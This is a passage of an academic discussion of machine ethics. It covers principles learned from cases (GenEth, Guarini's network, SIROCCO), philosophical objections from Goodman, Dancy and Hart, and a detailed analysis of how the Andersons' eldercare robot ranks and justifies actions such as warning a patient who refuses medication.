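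The four rules disagree when less autonomy is at stake. Suppose the car can also nudge the steering wheel, which we score as 0 on autonomy, compared with 1 for leaving the driver alone and −1 for taking control:

| Lower bound on Δautonomy | Leave alone or take control (differential 2) | Leave alone or nudge (differential 1) | Two actions equal on autonomy (differential 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Leave alone | Tied | Tied |
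| 0 | Leave alone | Leave alone | Tied |
| 1 | Leave alone | Leave alone | No verdict |
| 2 | Leave alone | No verdict | No verdict |

Under GenEth's rule, the car may nudge the wheel of a driver who is doing nothing wrong, but under the next two rules it should not.

The number of candidates grows when we include the duties to prevent collisions and to stay in the lane. A clause then has three bounds, and 36 clauses fit the verdict on Case 1. None of them also fits Case 2, the weaving driver. But 144 principles with two clauses fit both cases, and any two of these principles give different verdicts on some possible comparison.

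The best reply is that people can choose the next case to separate the remaining rules. If ethicists judge that the car should leave the driver alone rather than nudge the wheel, the bounds of −1 and 2 no longer fit. The other two rules differ only over actions that are equal on autonomy, which the car would have to choose between on other grounds anyway. When the list of features is fixed and the scores are limited to a few whole numbers, a patient ethicist can remove most of the uncertainty that matters.

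But the rule GenEth learns also depends partly on the fixed list of features. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined later to be blue. The rule "respect the driver's autonomy until 2030 and ignore it afterwards" likewise fits all the driving cases, but GenEth cannot learn it because nobody entered the date as a feature. Leaving the date out is sensible, but the ethicist made that choice before the program learned anything from the verdicts.

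Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, later raised the possibility that nothing in a person's past answers or thoughts settles which rule the person was following. If so, there may be no fact about which of the four bounds the ethicists had in mind. This is less troubling for the Andersons than for philosophers of language, because the Andersons need a rule whose verdicts ethicists would accept, even if it isn't one the ethicists already had in mind.

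### How people infer the scope of a rule

Children also have to infer rules from a few examples. The philosopher Shaun Nichols explains how they do it with the "size principle". Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples and each is contained in the next, the smallest is the most probable. May (2023) illustrates this with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*. A friend picks one of several dice with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but a roll below 6 has a probability of 5/6 with the six-sided die and only 1/2 with the ten-sided one. Over 12 rolls, the results are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

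Suppose adults tell a child off for breaking promises. The rule might forbid only breaking one's own promises, or it might also forbid letting other people break theirs. If the broader rule held, we would expect adults to object sometimes when the child lets someone else break a promise. If they never do, the narrower rule is more probable. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that children could learn rules narrower than utilitarian ones in this way from scant and ambiguous evidence.

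In their experiments, participants who saw a single violation, in which somebody intentionally caused an outcome, inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not merely allowing it. The size principle alone gives only weak support for a conclusion from one example. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also rely on what Goodman called an overhypothesis. Most of the rules people have learned concern what one does rather than what one allows, so they expect a new rule to be similar. The rival explanation is that this expectation is innate.

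People infer who a rule protects in much the same way. If all the examples of wrongful theft involve victims from the learner's own community, the narrow rule "don't steal from us" fits the examples best. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, conclude that we don't need a tribal bias to explain how people acquire such norms. So a learner can reason well from the evidence and still end up with a bad rule.

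These learners prefer narrow rules, whereas GenEth prefers broad ones. GenEth's tie over the driver who swerves around a child arose because the clause about lane-keeping had no condition on harm. The narrowest clause that fits the weaving driver includes such a condition, because nobody was in danger in that case, so it would not support steering the car back towards the child. But if all the other clauses were equally narrow, none would support leaving the driver in control, and the principle would give no verdict. A household robot could then ask someone what to do, but there would be no time to ask when a car is about to hit a child.

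The size principle also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule covers. This is roughly true when parents correct whatever a child happens to do, but less so when ethicists select cases because they are instructive. Some kind of case may then be missing from the list only because nobody thought of it.

### Features that change sides

GenEth's lower bounds and Horty's factors both depend on the assumption that a feature always favours the same side. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects that assumption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no longer even a weak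 reason to believe it is red. Reasons for action vary too. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour if the point is to protest against the law.

Dancy calls this variability the holism of reasons. He argues that moral reasons probably work the same way, since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, and it would be strange if they had their own logic. A moral principle, even one about a prima facie duty, requires a feature to count the same way wherever it occurs. If features don't have to count the same way everywhere, moral thinking cannot depend on principles, although a few reasons might happen never to vary.

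One of Dancy's examples is hard for a program that scores duties. Wiping a sweating person's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it. Dancy thinks that if the person is a torturer at work, his discomfort gives us no reason to wipe his brow. A robot with a duty to relieve discomfort would score wiping above not wiping, and so would wipe his brow. A duty to prevent harm would not count against this, because the victim suffers equally either way.

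Generalists, who think moral thought needs principles, can reply by adding conditions. Discomfort counts unless it comes from doing wrong, and a promise counts unless it was extracted by force or was a promise to do something immoral. Dancy answers that such a list may have no natural end, and that the additions aren't reasons. The absence of force, for example, only enables the promise to be a reason for keeping it. He seems right about that, but a robot with the longer rule would still act correctly. Alcaraz and colleagues can even preserve his distinction, because their model gives every reason a default weight and requires undercutters or modifiers to explain any departure from it.

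Other generalists concede that most reasons vary from case to case but defend a small core that doesn't. For instance, whether his son's expecting him in London gives Dancy a reason to go depends on whether Dancy promised. The philosopher Roger Crisp looks for the core in the virtues, so that an action's being honest or generous always counts in its favour. The torturer example is meant as a counterexample to this view. A generalist could answer that wiping the torturer's brow isn't truly considerate, but then somebody has to judge what is truly considerate before the principle can be applied.

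This dispute affects how many principles fit a given case. With three duties and differentials from −2 to 2, there are 125 possible lists of differentials. If a feature could count in either direction depending on the others, any set of these lists could be a principle, and more than 10³⁷ principles would fit the verdict on Case 1. If a principle must be a single clause of lower bounds, only 36 fit. Dancy accepts that one case guarantees nothing about another, but he thinks experience teaches us what to look out for and how it might matter.

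### A neural network for killing and letting die

Critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong on Dancy's view, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might provide an answer. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, divides the suggestion into two claims. The first is that a network can generalise from moral cases it has learned to new ones, and the second is that it can do so without using any general standards.

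Guarini built a small network to test them. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and most cases also include one or more motives or consequences. For example, killing to make money is impermissible, and killing in self-defence to save many innocent people is permissible. Guarini fed in each description one phrase at a time, and the network built up a representation of it across 24 internal units. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

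Some of them imitate philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself, which Thomson compares to a pregnancy that results from rape. Some people accept disconnecting the violinist, because this only lets him die, but reject abortion as killing. Guarini trained the network to classify cases as these people would, using four cases of each kind. It then classified all 33 test cases of each kind in the same way, which supports the claim about generalising, at least in this tiny domain.

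Guarini tested the other claim by looking at what single features contributed. The network classified a killing with no motive or consequence as impermissible, although it had never trained on such a case. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless placeholder and gave freedom from a burden as the result, the output was "permissible". The two features therefore seem to have opposite effects on the classification.

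In a harder case that combined them, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had learned to do, but represented it internally more like the permissible cases. According to Guarini, freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the internal units, but the connections to the output change the weights so that killing prevails. This would be hard to explain if the network treated killing to escape a burden only as an indivisible whole. Guarini concludes that the network is best understood as having implicit contributory standards, under which a feature always counts in the same direction but not always by the same amount.

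This is good evidence against the indivisible-whole reading, but Dancy's own view is more moderate. He agrees that separate features contribute and denies only that they must contribute the same way each time. In the cases Guarini describes, killing always counts against an action, so the network unsurprisingly learned to treat it that way. A fairer test of Dancy's view would include features that count for an action in some cases and against it in others, and a network might well learn those too.

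Guarini also suggests that the disagreement is about whether the conditions that switch a reason on or off are "surveyable", meaning that the list of them is short enough to use as a premise. A standard can guide reasoning only if they are. The list may well be short enough for a medication robot, since a patient's refusal loses its force if the patient is confused, misinformed or under pressure, and perhaps in a few other circumstances. The list could be far longer for promises between friends.

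### What counts as harm

Rules can also fail to settle a case because of their wording. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. He discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles.

The care robot has the same difficulty with the rule that it should challenge a refusal if a missed dose would do harm. To apply the rule, the robot needs the premise that missing this dose would do harm. The rule doesn't define harm, so we can't deduce from it whether a sleepless night counts. We could define harm as serious suffering, but then somebody has to interpret "serious". However many definitions we add, at some point a person has to judge whether the case fits them.

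Once a physician has specified which effects of a missed dose count as harm, the robot can deduce the rest. The computer scientist Bruce McLaren therefore goes too far in his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) when he concludes that first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is not applicable to ethical principles because they are abstract. But the physician's decision is part of the moral reasoning, and it happens outside the logic.

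Past decisions can help with such judgments. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has published opinions on difficult cases since 1958, more than 600 according to NSPE's *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020). When the board applies a provision of the engineers' code to particular facts, it makes the provision's meaning more definite. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, call this operationalising a principle. They built SIROCCO to retrieve decided cases, and the code provisions applied in them, for engineers and students analysing a new case.

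Suppose an engineer inspects a building for a client who wants the findings kept secret, and discovers that the wiring is dangerous. Engineers must protect the public, but they must also keep their clients' confidences. SIROCCO searches for decided cases in which similar facts brought these obligations into conflict. It doesn't issue a verdict, so the engineer has to compare the cases and decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify breaking the client's confidence.

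This division of labour is a sensible response to open texture, but the program still depends on some interpretation. Someone has to describe the new case in SIROCCO's limited language before the program can retrieve anything, and two engineers might describe the same wiring differently. McLaren and Ashley provided a web tool to keep descriptions consistent, and tested how sensitive retrieval was to small variations in them. In *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, McLaren and Ashley (2001) later add that a case-based reasoning (CBR) program must also assess whether its cases are similar enough to the new one to justify any advice.

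Programs that do give verdicts need the same interpretation, but at an earlier stage. Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, trained an advisory system on clinical cases using the principles of Beauchamp and Childress. They report difficulty turning beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy into inputs an algorithm could use.

### Whether the verdicts are right

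Even a rule that fits every case, and whose terms everyone agrees on, only reproduces the verdicts of the people who judged the cases. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that matching these verdicts gives the rule no moral authority. A collection of verdicts, treated as data, only describes what some people thought, and no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. For example, "Lying is unethical" does not follow from "Many people find deception unethical."

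Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what would make the argument valid, but that premise is a moral claim that needs its own defence. It is also doubtful, because people favour their own groups and often fail to notice wrongdoing that benefits them. Designers could try to remove biased verdicts from the data, but they would need a moral principle to recognise the bias, and learning that principle from the same data would be circular. Kim and colleagues conclude that machines need principles with an independent justification in ethical theory.

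In their own proposal, machine learning supplies only the facts. Suppose a delivery robot plans to sound an ambulance siren whenever it is late, so that people clear the pavement. One of their principles requires, roughly, that a plan would still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons adopted it. Observation can help to show whether it would. If everyone who was late did this, people would soon ignore the sirens, so the plan fails the test even if most people surveyed approve of it.

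Philosophers disagree about ethical theories at least as much as about cases. Kim and colleagues explain only briefly why their principles are reasonable and leave the full defence to other works.

Anderson and Anderson accept verdicts as evidence but would let machines decide only where ethicists agree. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. They would not give everyone's verdict equal weight, because they consider ethics a field of expertise that takes much study and experience (Anderson and Anderson 2007, *Machine Ethics*).

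Requiring agreement protects against one ethicist's mistakes, but not against mistakes that most ethicists share. In the early 1960s, many American doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A medication robot that learned from them would have given autonomy far too little weight. The requirement is also hard to apply, because a learned principle applies to cases no ethicist has seen. The Andersons' driving principle came entirely from agreed cases, yet it permits the car to steer back towards the child. To follow the Andersons' advice, a machine would need some way to tell when a new case is too different from the agreed ones, which is the problem McLaren and Ashley set for their program.

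Another reply is to correct the verdicts before using them. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) suggests asking what people would say if they were not misinformed, confused or biased. It takes this method from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who applied it to public opinion on capital punishment. The method works well for missing facts, since researchers can supply them and ask again. It helps less with bias, because researchers have to decide which influences count as biases, and so face the circle that Kim and colleagues describe.

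### Correcting rules and verdicts together

Goodman had considered a similar circle in logic. We justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they produce inferences we accept. He thought the circle was harmless, because we can amend a rule that yields an unacceptable inference and reject an inference that breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium applies the same idea to ethics. We start with the moral judgments we are most confident in, look for principles that fit them, and see what else those principles imply. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, we give up whichever we are less sure of.

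For example, a hospital's rule might fit 20 verdicts in which staff respected an informed refusal. In the next case, staff want the robot to override an elderly woman's informed refusal. They could add an exception to the rule, or they might realise that they would have respected the same refusal from a younger patient, and withdraw their verdict. They would then have used a rule drawn from their own judgments to find a bias in one of those judgments. This answers part of the circularity objection, though it would not work if the 20 earlier verdicts had the same bias.

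GenEth automates only one direction of this process. Its principle must fit every verdict, so the program can change the principle to suit a new case but can never identify a verdict as the likely mistake. The genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues doesn't need a perfect fit, so people could review the training cases it gets wrong and ask whether the weights or the verdicts are wrong.

Independently justified principles can also be part of the equilibrium. We can weigh a principle such as the one about the siren against our judgments and be willing to revise either. Kim and colleagues would object that this still lets people's judgments partly determine what is right. The alternative is to keep a principle however bad its results seem, which few people would accept in a machine that looks after patients.

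A more serious problem is that people can reach equilibrium in more than one way. May describes how many Americans changed their minds about homosexuality after a relative or friend came out as gay. They loved and respected a daughter in a same-sex relationship while condemning other relationships like hers, and they noticed the inconsistency. Many resolved it by accepting all gay people, but they could have become just as consistent by rejecting their daughter's relationship.

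## Justifying an action by deduction from the learned principle

Even if doubts remain about a learned principle, a robot can use it both to choose an action and to show why it chose it. The most developed example is an eldercare robot that the Andersons built with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. It is a value-driven agent, which means it chooses its next action by ranking all its options with a principle learned from cases. Commercial robots already do some of the same eldercare tasks. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a companion robot that keeps track of its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

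### How the robot ranks its options

The Andersons' robot has six possible actions. It can recharge its battery, remind a patient to take a medication, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to its waiting position and look for a task.

Ten true-or-false perceptions represent the situation. Two are whether the battery is low and whether it is fully charged. The others are whether it is time for a medication, whether the robot has reminded the patient, whether the patient has refused, whether the patient has been immobile for long, whether the robot has tried to engage the patient, whether interaction is lacking, whether the robot has given a warning, and whether the patient has ignored the warning.

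A decision tree uses these perceptions to score each action on seven duties. The duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid a lack of interaction, respect the patient's autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility. As before, scores run from −2 (much violated) to 2 (much satisfied).

The principle compares the actions two at a time. It has ten clauses, learned from ethicists' verdicts in the same way as GenEth's driving rules. Each row below gives the minimum differentials at which one action can be preferable to another, and "any" means the minimum is too low to exclude anything.

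| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Interaction | Autonomy | Preventing immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | any | any | −2 | any | any | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | any | any | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | any | 1 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
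| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | any | 1 | −1 | any | any | −1 |

A sorting routine uses these comparisons to rank the six actions, and the robot carries out the first. The robot can repeat this about ten times a second, so it can respond quickly when the situation changes.

In an example from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding the patient scores 1 on commitments and every other action scores −1. Recharging is two degrees better than reminding for readiness, but clause 8 allows a gain in commitments to outweigh a loss of up to three degrees of readiness. Reminding is preferable to the other four actions under the same clause, so the robot reminds the patient.

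Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, implemented the agent in a simulated robot and a real one. An earlier prototype ran on a Nao, a small humanoid, and Anderson and Anderson believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. These implementations show that a machine can carry out the procedure, but we have to look at the scores and comparisons to judge whether it chooses well.

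### A refused medication

Liao and colleagues work through a situation in which it is time for a medication, the robot has reminded the patient, and the patient has refused. The battery is fully charged, and the other six perceptions are false. The decision tree scores all four main options at 0 on commitments, interaction and preventing immobility. Their other scores are:

| Action | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
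|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Recharge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other two actions, engaging the patient and reminding again, satisfy no duty at all. Subtracting each rival's scores from those for warning gives the differentials, which are 0 on the three duties left out of the table:

| Warning compared with | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Clauses met |
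|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3, 5 |
| Recharging | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 7, 10 |
| Seeking a task | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 7 |

Warning prevents as much harm as notifying and intrudes less on the patient's autonomy. It is preferable to recharging and seeking a task because it prevents more harm, and clause 7 then allows any loss of autonomy and a loss of up to two degrees of good. No clause favors any of these three actions over warning. The full order is warn, notify, seek a task, recharge, engage, remind, and all 15 pairwise comparisons agree with it.

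A justification to give the patient could be: "You have refused your medication, so I am warning you that I may have to notify the nurse. Doing nothing would protect you less from harm, and calling the nurse right away would give you less say."

The choice of clause affects how easily a program could produce such a sentence. When comparing warning with notifying, Liao and colleagues cite clause 5, which requires only that warning be no worse on any duty, except that it may be one degree worse on readiness. Clause 3 is a better source for the explanation because it requires a gain in autonomy, whereas clause 5 would hold even if the two actions were equally good for autonomy.

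### The same decision as a set of arguments

The sorted list contains no reasons. Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, acknowledge that their robot could not explain its actions because much of its knowledge was implicit. They reconstruct its decisions in assumption-based argumentation, a version of formal argumentation in which only assumptions can be attacked.

Here the assumptions are that the ethical consequences of an action, represented by its seven scores, are acceptable. An action rule leads from such an assumption to the action. A principle rule leads from the acceptable consequences of one action, together with a clause, to the conclusion that another action's consequences are unacceptable. In simplified notation, with one action rule and two principle rules:

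```
warn                    ← acceptable(warn)
unacceptable(recharge)  ← clause_7, acceptable(warn)
unacceptable(notify)    ← clause_5, acceptable(warn)
```

The refused medication case produces four action rules and six principle rules, which give ten arguments. Three of these start from the assumption that warning is acceptable and attack the arguments for recharging, notifying and seeking a task. Three others favor notifying over recharging, notifying over seeking a task, and seeking a task over recharging, but they fail because they rest on assumptions that the first three defeat. Nothing attacks the argument for warning. The only extension therefore contains that argument and the three that attack its rivals, so warning is justified in the strong sense of belonging to every extension.

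This also explains why the robot did not do something else. It warned rather than recharged because warning prevents more harm, and clause 7 ranks preventing harm above readiness. Both actions do the same amount of good, so the explanation can leave out the duty to do good.

Liao and colleagues normally give an action rule only to actions that satisfy at least one duty, since they expect the others to be less preferable. That expectation is correct here, but not always. Suppose recharging scores 1 on readiness and −2 on preventing harm, and another action scores 0 on every duty. The second action is preferable by clause 7, but without an action rule it can neither be justified nor attack recharging. If these were the only two options, the arguments would justify recharging.

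### When the sensors disagree

All this takes the perceptions as given, but sensors can contradict each other. In another example by Liao and colleagues, the robot's readings are that its battery is low and that it is fully charged, and also that the battery is abnormal. A separate layer of arguments settles the facts before the moral comparison begins. It has three rules:

```
not_full  ← low
not_low   ← full, normal
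abnormal  ←
```

The robot may assume that each battery reading is correct and that the battery is normal. The low reading attacks the full reading by the first rule. The full reading could attack back by the second rule, but only if the battery is normal, and the third rule defeats that assumption. The robot concludes that its battery is low.

Without the information that the battery is abnormal, the two readings would attack each other, like the arguments about Nixon's pacifism. The result would be two preferred extensions and no settled situation to pass to the moral layer. The designers could tell the robot to believe the low reading as a precaution, but that would settle a question of fact with a practical judgment about which mistake is worse.

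With the low reading accepted, recharging scores 2 on readiness instead of 1. Warning still beats it by clause 7, which allows any loss of readiness. Liao and colleagues state that all the principle rules stay the same, but they overlook that recharging and seeking a task are now tied. Recharging is now three degrees better for readiness, so clause 9 supports it, while clause 4 still supports seeking a task because that does more good. The tie doesn't affect the decision here, but if these were the two best options, a robot with a low and faulty battery could seek a task instead of recharging.

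### Whether the arguments match the ranking

The robot chooses an action by sorting the options, and the arguments only reconstruct that choice. If the sorting and the arguments could give different results, the arguments might justify an action for reasons unrelated to why the robot took it. Liao and colleagues therefore set out to prove that the reconstruction is sound and complete. Their theorem states that an action can come first in the robot's ordering if and only if it is the conclusion of an argument in some extension. If only one action can come first, it should be the only one justified in every extension.

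The proof assumes that the first action in the list is at least as preferable as every other action. Sorting guarantees this only if the relation is transitive, which means that if A is at least as preferable as B, and B is at least as preferable as C, then A is at least as preferable as C. Anderson and Anderson assumed transitivity in 2014, when they wrote that a principle can define a transitive relation that divides actions into ranked groups of equally preferable actions.

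Clause 5 breaks the assumption, because it tolerates a loss of one degree of readiness. Imagine that the robot can deliver a reminder by calling from its charging dock, from the doorway, or at the bedside. All three honour its commitment equally, with a score of 1, and they differ only in how much charge they use:

| Reminder given from | Readiness | Compared with the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | Tied |
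| Doorway | 0 | Tied |
| Bedside | −1 | |

The bedside reminder is one degree worse than the doorway reminder. Clause 5 allows a difference of one degree, so these two are tied. The doorway reminder is tied with the dock reminder for the same reason. But the bedside reminder is two degrees worse than the dock reminder, and no clause allows that when nothing else differs, so the dock reminder is strictly preferable to the bedside reminder.

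A shopper who ignores price differences of one euro is in the same position. He treats €10 and €11 as equal, and €11 and €12 as equal, but prefers paying €10 to paying €12. The tolerance in clause 5 probably comes from GenEth's bias toward general clauses.

A sorting routine usually saves time by not comparing every pair. Given the list bedside, doorway, dock, it may compare only neighbours, move nothing, and leave the worst reminder first. If the dock comes first in the original list, it stays first. The robot's action can therefore depend on the order in which someone listed its options.

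The theorem fails here too. Liao and colleagues write an ordering as a chain in which each action is at least as preferable as the next, and bedside, doorway, dock is such a chain. But no extension contains the argument for the bedside reminder. The argument for the dock reminder attacks it, and only the argument for the doorway reminder attacks the dock argument. But the doorway argument also attacks the bedside argument, so any set that defended the bedside argument would have to both include the doorway argument and defeat it.

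One could save this half of the theorem by requiring the first action in an ordering to be at least as preferable as all the others. The other half would still fail, because the principle sometimes gives no verdict. Suppose the robot is talking with a patient who ought to take a walk. It can press the patient to go, suggest it once, or leave the subject alone:

| Action | Interaction | Doing good | Autonomy |
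|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Suggest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Clause 3 lets one degree of autonomy outweigh one degree of good, so leaving the subject alone beats suggesting, and suggesting beats pressing. Leaving the subject alone and pressing differ by two degrees of good, which is more than clause 3 allows, and no other clause ranks either above the other.

In the argumentation framework, only suggesting attacks pressing, and leaving the patient alone defeats that attack. The only extension therefore contains arguments for both leaving the patient alone and pressing the patient. Pressing is fully justified in the framework, although suggesting is strictly preferable to it and pressing can never come first in an ordering.

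The principle can even rank actions in a cycle. Suppose three actions score (1, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 1) on preventing harm, autonomy and preventing immobility, and all three satisfy some other duty equally. Clause 10 ranks the first above the second and the second above the third, but clause 1 ranks the third above the first. None of the three is then justified in any extension, although the robot's list still has to begin with one of them.

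None of this affects the refused medication case, where warning is preferable to every other action in direct comparison. The published tables contain no such trio, and six quite different actions may rarely produce one. The robot could also easily avoid the problem by comparing all 15 pairs of its six actions and accepting an action only if it is at least as preferable as every other. This test would exclude the bedside reminder. It would leave the robot without an answer about the walk or the circle, but the robot could then refer the question to a person, as GenEth does when it finds a contradiction.

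### What the justification leaves out

Even when the arguments and the ranking agree, the derivation shows only that warning is preferable if warning scores 1 on preventing harm and seeking a task scores −1. It does not justify those scores, which come from the decision tree that a program learned from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. The robot therefore depends on two inductions, one from ethicists' agreed verdicts to the principle and another from one ethicist's scores to the tree. The tree must also generalise, because ten true-or-false perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, though some, such as a battery both low and full, should never occur.

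Much of the robot's moral behaviour depends on the tree. With the scores in the table, warning is at least as good as notifying on every duty, so any sensible principle would rank warning first. The robot is supposed to notify the overseer if the patient ignores the warning, but none of the ten clauses refers to warnings, so the robot will notify only if the tree changes the scores.

The ten perceptions also don't include which drug the patient has refused or how much harm a missed dose would do. Unless somebody adjusts the tree for each drug, the robot will give the same scores, warning and justification for a vitamin pill as for insulin.

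The earlier Nao prototype did distinguish them. An overseer entered the greatest harm that could follow from a missed dose, the number of hours before that harm would occur, and the corresponding figures for the benefit. The program then adjusted the scores as time passed. In Anderson and Anderson's scenario for such a robot, a patient who is busy talking postpones a drug that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this. Later, when he will soon be in severe pain without the drug, the robot reminds him again. It fetches a nurse when he ignores the reminder.

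A decision tree is readable, so adding it to the explanation should not be hard. The robot could then report which perceptions led to each score, but that would still not explain why refusing a medication counts as one degree of harm.

The derivation also takes the clauses for granted. Clause 7 lets one degree of harm prevention outweigh any loss of autonomy, and no clause lets a gain in autonomy outweigh even one degree of harm. But the principle that MedEthEx learned protects a religious patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic. The difference is defensible, since warning a patient or notifying an overseer only brings in a human, who can still respect the refusal. However, a patient told that the robot "respects autonomy" might not expect that duty to have so little weight.

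Clause 1 is stranger because it makes an action preferable if it is two degrees better at preventing persistent immobility, no matter how much more harm it allows. This may be sensible if a motionless patient has probably collapsed, but not if the patient is asleep in an armchair while another danger goes unattended. A reader can at least find this clause and ask the ethicists what they intended.

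Anderson and Anderson propose tracing each clause of the principle back to the cases it came from and using those cases, by analogy, as further support for the action. GenEth already draws a graph that links every case to a clause it satisfies. Liao and colleagues have not represented this connection in their formalism and leave it to future work.

The graph alone would not be enough. The driving case with the hay bale satisfies both the clause on collisions and the clause on harm, but the graph links it only to the clause on collisions. A case that a clause excludes may also determine the value of a bound. For example, GenEth raised the first lane-keeping bound to 1 to exclude the negative of Case 1. Explaining that bound would require citing both the excluded case and the weaving driver whom the clause covers.

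### How people respond to such justifications

Liao and colleagues did not test their explanations on patients or nurses. They rely on the experiment mentioned earlier, in which justifications changed people's attitudes most. In that experiment, reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field.

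Research on expert systems distinguishes a justification, which explains the reasons for a program's reasoning steps, from a trace, which only lists the steps. A list of scores and clause numbers is closer to a trace, so the experiment supports telling a patient that preventing harm matters more here than keeping a full battery, but not necessarily showing the patient the derivation.

Ye and Johnson expect their results to hold in other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgment, and are hard to check. Moral decisions fit that description well. But if people can't easily check a decision, a justification that persuades them is weak evidence that the decision is right.

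The evidence about robots is more recent and much larger. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants on robots that have to break one norm to uphold another. A justification, which names the norms and values that the action upheld, reduced people's disapproval and restored their trust more than an explanation that gave only the robot's reason for acting. This was true even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done, although they still blamed it for the particular action.

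This is encouraging for the eldercare robot, whose duties are already values that a program could name. It also suggests that the robot should not treat regained trust as agreement, because a patient may find the robot trustworthy after a good justification and still think it should not have called the nurse.

An explanation also has to be believable coming from a robot. Earlier experiments found that people suspect bad intentions or hidden risks when someone makes an overly generous offer, such as a cookie together with two dollars, without sufficient explanation. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, note that the robot in those experiments explained its offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. They repeated the experiment, taking plausibility into account, and found that plausible explanations reduce the suspicion.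 A patient could well be suspicious of a robot that claims to be worried about him, although the offers in these experiments were not moral dilemmas.

The Andersons' own idea of a good justification is simpler than a derivation. In an imagined scene in Scientific American, two residents want the television remote for different programmes. The robot gives it to one of them and tells the other that this is fair because she watched her favourite show the day before. The explanation consists of one value and one fact, and she can dispute both. The eldercare robot could not give this explanation, because fairness is not one of its seven duties.

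The patient who refuses a medication will probably ask why the robot can't just leave him alone. Of the six actions, seeking another task is the closest to that, and the robot can use the arguments to answer that it would prevent less harm. If the patient then asks what harm, the robot can give only the number −1.

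## Values as the strength of arguments

A patient who hears the eldercare robot's justification may accept every fact in it and still object, because he cares more about being left alone than about avoiding some harm. The robot's principle ranks the duties the same way for everyone, so it cannot reflect his view. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon describes a form of argumentation in which the people who hear the arguments do the ranking.

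Bench-Capon builds on the legal philosopher Chaim Perelman, who thought that people can disagree about a decision without either side making a mistake in logic. For example, some people want higher taxes to promote equality and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree on what each policy would do and that equality and enterprise are both good, but disagree about which matters more. Bench-Capon calls people who share a ranking of values an audience.

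### When an attack fails

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

`VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩`

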